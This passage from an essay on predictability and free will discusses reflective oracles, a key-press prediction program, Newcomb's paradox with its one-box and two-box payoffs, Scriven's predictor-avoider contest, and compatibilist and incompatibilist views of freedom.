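Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano applied this idea to programs in *Reflective Oracles* (2015). Their oracle takes a machine M and a probability p, and answers whether M outputs 1 with a probability greater than p. M may consult the oracle, even about itself. The oracle must answer 1 (yes) if the true probability is above p and 0 (no) if it is below p. If the two are equal, the oracle may answer at random. The paper proves that such an oracle exists.

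Dowe's defiant generator becomes a machine M that asks an oracle whether M will output 1 with probability greater than 1/2, then outputs the opposite of the answer (1 for yes, 0 for no). If the probability were above 1/2, the oracle would have to answer 1 and M would always output 0, which is a contradiction. A probability below 1/2 fails in the same way. The probability must therefore be 1/2, which is consistent if the oracle answers this question with a fair coin flip. A second machine can find out that M's probability is 1/2 by asking about other thresholds, because the oracle gives them definite answers, such as 1 for 0.4 and 0 for 0.6.

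M still outputs the opposite of the oracle's answer in every run, so that answer is always wrong as a prediction of M's next bit. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (2026) defines the oracle so that each call uses fresh randomness. A second machine that asks the same question therefore gets a separate coin flip and predicts M's bit correctly half the time. The oracle makes the probabilities consistent, but Dowe's point about individual bits still holds.

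Researchers have mainly used these oracles to address the grain of truth problem. A Bayesian player can learn how others behave if the player's prior gives nonzero probability to what they really do. But the best response to a class of strategies often lies outside the class, just as the average over all computable predictors is not computable. In 2016 Jan Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein used reflective oracles to define a class that contains its own best responses. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) develops this approach and also constructs an agent with consistent beliefs about its own policy. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) uses a related oracle that answers questions about the agent's own average over possible universes, so those universes can include agents of the same kind.

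An agent may be unable to obtain a consistent answer in time, even when one exists. Some reflective oracles are limit computable, meaning a program can produce a series of estimates that eventually settles on the oracle's answer probabilities. The program gives no general signal that the estimates have settled, so Sterkenburg's objection to Levin's predictions applies here too. A real agent would have to act on a provisional estimate, and an opponent with the same program and more time could calculate that estimate and defy it.

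### People against a key-press program

An informal classroom test suggests that people are bad at defying predictions and at acting randomly. In *PHYS771 Lecture 18*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson describes a program he wrote for a class at Berkeley. People repeatedly typed "f" or "d", and the program tried to predict the next key. It was right 70% to 80% of the time. Aaronson attributes its success to patterns in people's typing, such as switching keys too often. He couldn't beat the program even though he knew exactly how it worked.

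One student held Aaronson's key-press prediction program to exactly 50%, and explained that he "just used his free will". Aaronson gives neither the number of participants nor the number of key presses, so it is impossible to say how surprising one such score is. Flipping a coin to choose each key would also hold the program to 50% on average, while successfully defying its predictions would have pushed its score towards zero.

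Adam Pearce made a web version in 2019, and Critical Web Design's *8.1 Randomness* also gives it a success rate of about 70%. The program finds every earlier occurrence of the player's last four key presses and guesses the key that followed more often. This is a Markov model of order 4, and the player could defy it as the generator defied the toy guessers, by keeping 32 running counts in mind, two for each of the 16 possible runs of four keys. A player who can see the guess before typing doesn't need the counts and can win every time by pressing the other key.

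## Newcomb's paradox and free will

Anyone who sees a prediction before acting can make it false by doing something else. Newcomb's paradox is about what a player should do when the prediction is hidden and a million dollars depends on it. The physicist William Newcomb devised the problem in 1960, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969.

Dowe (2010) mentions neither Newcomb's paradox nor free will in the section that sets out the elusive model paradox most fully, so applying the paradox to them goes beyond what Dowe argues there. Other people made the main arguments about prediction and freedom, several of them decades before Dowe's paradox.

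### One box or two

A predictor with an excellent record sets two boxes before a player, who may take the large box alone or take both. The small box is transparent and holds $1,000. The large box is opaque. The predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the large box if it predicted that the player would take only that one, and has left the box empty if it predicted that the player would take both. The player knows all of this.

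| | Prediction: large box only | Prediction: both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Player takes the large box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Player takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The argument for taking both boxes is that the money is already in place, so a player who also takes the small box leaves with $1,000 more, whatever the large box holds.

The case for taking one is that people who do so usually get rich. If the predictor is right with probability p whichever choice the player makes, the expected winnings are

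large box only: p × $1,000,000

both boxes: $1,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000,000

If the predictor is right with probability p = 0.9, the expected payoff is $900,000 for taking one box and $101,000 for taking both. The two payoffs are equal at p = 0.5005, so the predictor only has to be slightly better than chance for taking one box to have the higher expected payoff.

The physicists David Wolpert and Gregory Benford argued in 2013 that the two answers belong to two different games. In one game, the player's choice and the predictor's accuracy together determine how probable each prediction is. In the other, the probability of each prediction is the same whatever the player chooses. Each game has an obvious best choice, but the usual wording of the problem doesn't specify which game the player is in. They added that the conflict doesn't depend on how accurate the predictor is, or even on whether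 the "prediction" comes before or after the choice.

The two games can't be the same. Suppose the prediction is independent of the choice, and is "large box only" with probability q. It is then right with probability q for a player who takes only the large box, and with probability 1 − q for a player who takes both. These probabilities add up to 1, so they can't both be 90%.

Many who would take both boxes deny that they have assumed independence. They can agree that the prediction and the choice are correlated and still deny that the choice affects the money. Dowe gives an example of such a correlation in a discussion of causality unrelated to Newcomb's problem. Newspaper B goes to print after newspaper A, but before A reaches the stands. Their stories will be much alike because both report the same events, and it would be imprecise to say that A caused B. In Newcomb's problem, the common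 cause is the player's character, or program, which the predictor studied and which later produces the choice. Wolpert and Benford explain why the two calculations disagree, but a player who believes in a common cause still has to decide which calculation to act on.

### Defying a hidden prediction

A player could make the choice hard to predict by tossing a coin, but Nozick stipulated that the predictor leaves the large box empty if it foresees that the player will randomise. A player who wants to defy the prediction therefore has to use calculation.

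Suppose the predictor is a program P that always gives an answer. A player D that is also a program can then defeat it as Dowe's generator defeats a guesser, by running P on D's own description and doing the opposite of what P predicts. A standard theorem of computing guarantees that a program can obtain its own description. If P works by simulating D in full, it must simulate D running P, which simulates D, and so on without end, as in Dowe's two-machine game, so it never fills the boxes. If P has a time limit, it needs a default prediction for when time runs out, and D can compute that default and do the opposite.

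D may not profit from beating the predictor. If the predictor's default is to leave the large box empty, D makes the prediction false by taking only that box and gets nothing, while a player who took both boxes would get $1,000. D does well only against a predictor whose default is to put the million in the large box.

A human player can't do any of this, because it would take the predictor's program, a complete description of the player's own brain and enough time to run the program on that description. The halting problem arises only for programs with no time limit, so it doesn't rule out Newcomb's predictor, since a player has to choose within, say, an hour. If the player is deterministic, a powerful enough computer could simulate that hour and stop. The player couldn't repeat the calculation in time if it would take them more than an hour.

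A reader commenting under Aaronson's *Quantum Computing Since Democritus Lecture 18* suggested using the halting problem directly. The player picks a program at random, takes only the large box if the program halts and takes both if it doesn't. To carry out this plan, the player needs a deadline, after which a program that is still running counts as one that never halts. A predictor who knows which program the player picked can run it up to the same deadline and get the same answer. The player's choice is therefore hard to predict only because the program is picked at random, and tossing a coin would work just as well.

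### Transparent boxes

Defying the prediction becomes easy if the large box is transparent too, because the player sees whether the million is there and so knows the prediction before choosing. The player now needs a choice for each case, which makes four possible plans.

| Plan | On seeing the million | On seeing an empty box | Predictions that would come true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always one | large box only | large box only | "large box only" |
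| Always both | both | both | "both" |
| Comply | large box only | both | either |
| Defy | both | large box only | neither |

The defiant player makes every prediction false, and needs no computing power to do it. Randomising doesn't help the predictor, because the player sees the result before choosing. The player gets $1,001,000 if the million is there. If it isn't, the player gives up $1,000 to prove the predictor wrong and gets nothing.

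The difficulty disappears if the predictor follows a different rule and puts the million in the large box only if the player, on seeing it full, would take that box alone. The defiant player would take both boxes in that case, so the predictor leaves the large box empty. The player then takes only the empty box and gets nothing. The predictor has made no mistake, because it predicted only what the player would have done on seeing the box full.

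Because a player can defy the forecast, a predictor that reveals its forecast of the actual choice cannot be right about every possible player. It can still be right about most people. If one player in a thousand is defiant and the predictor is right about all the others, its accuracy is 99.9%, while the original problem requires barely more than 50%.

Some philosophers go further and deny that anyone could face Newcomb's problem at all. J. L. Mackie wrote that the situation is "of a kind that simply cannot occur". Coelho (2025), in *against newcomb*, defends the same position. The post disagrees with the philosopher Arif Ahmed, who treats the problem as parallel to situations in real life. On Coelho's account, José Luis Bermúdez has shown that this reading leaves the player with no decision to make. Coelho prefers Terence Horgan's reading of the problem, but argues that on this reading it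 has no relevance to real life and nobody could rationally believe they were in it. The argument from defiance gives this position little support, because it rules out a predictor that never fails with anyone, and a player can face Newcomb's problem with a predictor that sometimes fails.

### Whether both sides can finish

In 1965 Michael Scriven imagined a similar contest, in which a predictor has all the relevant data and laws of nature, has enough computing power to use them, and keeps the prediction secret. But an avoider who wants to act against the prediction could have the same data, laws and computing power, and so could repeat the calculation, discover the prediction and do something else. Scriven concluded that human behaviour is essentially unpredictable when people are determined to avoid prediction.

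David Lewis and Jane Richardson replied in 1966 that the argument relies on the unstated assumption that both sides can finish their calculations. The predictor has to account for the avoider's calculations and the avoider has to duplicate the predictor's, so the more calculating either one does, the more the other has to do.

In a simple model, the predictor has *p* steps of calculation, the avoider has *a* steps, and reproducing someone else's calculation always takes more steps than the original did. The predictor can finish only if *p* is greater than *a*, and the avoider only if *a* is greater than *p*. Either condition can hold, but not both in the same contest. A predictor with two million steps may be able to foresee what an avoider with one million will do, and in a different contest, an avoider with four million may be able to escape that predictor.

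A prediction method that avoids full simulation wouldn't save Scriven's argument. If it let both the predictor and the avoider finish, the prediction would have to be both right and wrong, which is impossible. Lewis and Richardson's reply removes Scriven's proof that people are unpredictable, but it doesn't show that they are predictable.

The two universal machines in Dowe's game reach the same impasse, since each may always need more time to model the other. This similarity helps explain why Brand and Dowe see the halting problem in Lewis and Richardson's reply. But Scriven's predictor and avoider start with full information about each other, while Dowe's machines have to learn from the record of play. Lewis and Richardson also consider finite amounts of calculation, so one side runs out first and loses. Dowe's machines have no such limit, so their calculation can go on forever.

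Newcomb's problem is closer to Lewis and Richardson's version. The predictor could spend a year on its calculation before the player walks in, while the player may have only an hour. Even if their computers are equally fast, the predictor can foresee what the player will do, and the player cannot catch up.

### Foreseeing one's own choice

Some writers connect freedom with the fact that people can't foresee their own decisions. Donald MacKay, a British physicist who studied the brain, argued in 1960 that a choice can be open for the person making it even if the brain is deterministic.

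Suppose an observer works out from the state of a diner's brain that she will order tea. Her beliefs are part of that state. If she came to believe the prediction, her brain would change, and the observer's calculation would be out of date. The observer could try to allow for this and find a prediction that would be correct if she believed it. But it would then depend on her belief to be correct, so she would not be wrong to reject it. MacKay concluded that there is no description of her coming choice that she would be wrong to reject, and called the choice logically indeterminate.

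The diner may still order tea as predicted, and MacKay accepted that onlookers could be right to believe the prediction all along. Her choice is open only from her own point of view, so this is a weaker kind of freedom than many people want.

The physicist Seth Lloyd reached a similar position through the theory of computation. In "A Turing test for free will" (2012), he argues that quantum randomness adds chance to decisions but not freedom. He instead emphasizes that even a deterministic decision-maker can be unable to tell in advance what it will decide. He supports this with a form of the diagonal argument. If a general method could always foresee a decision in fewer steps than it takes to make one, a decision-maker could apply the method to itself and do the opposite. So, in general, a decision-maker can find out what it will decide only by going through the deliberation.

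Lloyd's test asks whether an agent makes decisions, can reason about its own reasoning, can model itself and others, and can predict its own decisions. An agent that answers yes to the first three and no to the last will tend to believe that it has free will. Lloyd applies the test to machines as well as people. The test is about belief, though, so an agent could pass it without having free will. *Uncomputability and free will*, also from 2012, likewise ties freedom to an agent's inability to foresee its own choice.

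Stephen Wolfram, the physicist who created the software Mathematica, makes a related claim with the idea of computational irreducibility: for many systems with simple rules, there is no quicker way to find out what they will do than to run them. Wolfram thinks this is how humans "end up freeing ourselves from the deterministic rules", and that it probably settles the old debate about determinism. The biologist Jerry Coyne disagrees in *Stephen Wolfram (and I) on free will* (2012), arguing that unpredictable behaviour from deterministic causes doesn't bear on the classical question. Coyne's argument is stronger, because a system that has to run through every step of its rules is still following them.

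### The observer who keeps quiet

A person who can't foresee their own decision may still be predictable to someone else. Aaronson objects to accounts like Lloyd's on the grounds that a fast enough outside computer could work out the decision before the person does. Lloyd's theorem measures computation in steps rather than seconds, so a machine that runs the same steps a thousand times faster than the brain will finish sooner. Its answer could be printed and kept in a sealed envelope until the person had decided.

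The writer Julian Sanchez makes the point with a small program, in a reply that Haspel (2003) quotes in *Bad Argument Clinic*. The program takes a prediction of its own output as input, either "yes" or "no", and prints the opposite. Nobody can give the program a correct prediction, but anyone who knows how it works can privately know what it will print once they know what they are going to tell it.

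This program is deterministic, and an electrician could build an equivalent from a switch and a lamp. Like Dowe's generator, it falsifies every prediction it receives, yet it has no beliefs, wishes or reasons. So when a person responds to a prediction by doing the opposite, they may be acting freely, but the failed prediction alone isn't evidence that they are.

The philosophers Stefan Rummens and Stefaan Cuypers drew the distinction behind this objection in 2010. A deterministic world is externally predictable, meaning that an observer outside it who knew its laws and its complete state at one time could calculate everything that follows. An embedded observer, who is part of the world and whose announcements affect what happens, may be unable to predict it. For example, if a device always lights the red bulb when someone predicts green, and the green bulb when someone predicts red, an embedded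 observer can't announce a correct forecast. Such failures don't refute determinism, because the device still obeys deterministic laws; they show only that some forecasts can't be both announced and true.

Sanchez's quiet observer falls between these two cases, since an observer can be inside the world and say nothing. Silence protects a prediction from a program that only reacts to predictions it receives, but not from Scriven's avoider, who can reconstruct an unspoken prediction given enough time.

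### Freedom without unpredictability

Compatibilists, who hold that free will can exist in a deterministic world, do not think free will requires unpredictability. On a common version of the view, which goes back to Thomas Hobbes and David Hume, people act freely when they do what they want and nobody forces or prevents them. For example, a woman finds a wallet full of cash and returns it to its owner. Her friends could have predicted this with near certainty because they know she is honest. It would be odd to say she acted less freely than someone who tossed a coin to decide whether to keep the money.

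Maya Bar-Hillel and Avishai Margalit argued in 1972 that if Newcomb's predictor existed, free choice would be an illusion, although players would still have to act as if they had it. A compatibilist can reply that the predictor succeeds because it knows how the player weighs reasons, and that a choice based on the player's own weighing of them deserves to be called free. The key-press program is a similar case on a small scale. It usually guessed what students would type, and nobody took this to mean that it had forced them to type it.

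Incompatibilists reject this account of freedom, but their main argument doesn't involve prediction either. In Peter van Inwagen's 1983 version, if determinism is true, our acts follow from the laws of nature and the state of the world before we were born. He argues that because we control neither the laws nor the remote past, we don't control what follows from them. If the argument works, it applies equally to defiant and compliant players. An incompatibilist who believes in free will must hold that earlier events don't determine our free choices, and that these choices differ from mere chance. Unpredictability isn't enough, since the decay of a radioactive atom is also unpredictable but isn't a choice.
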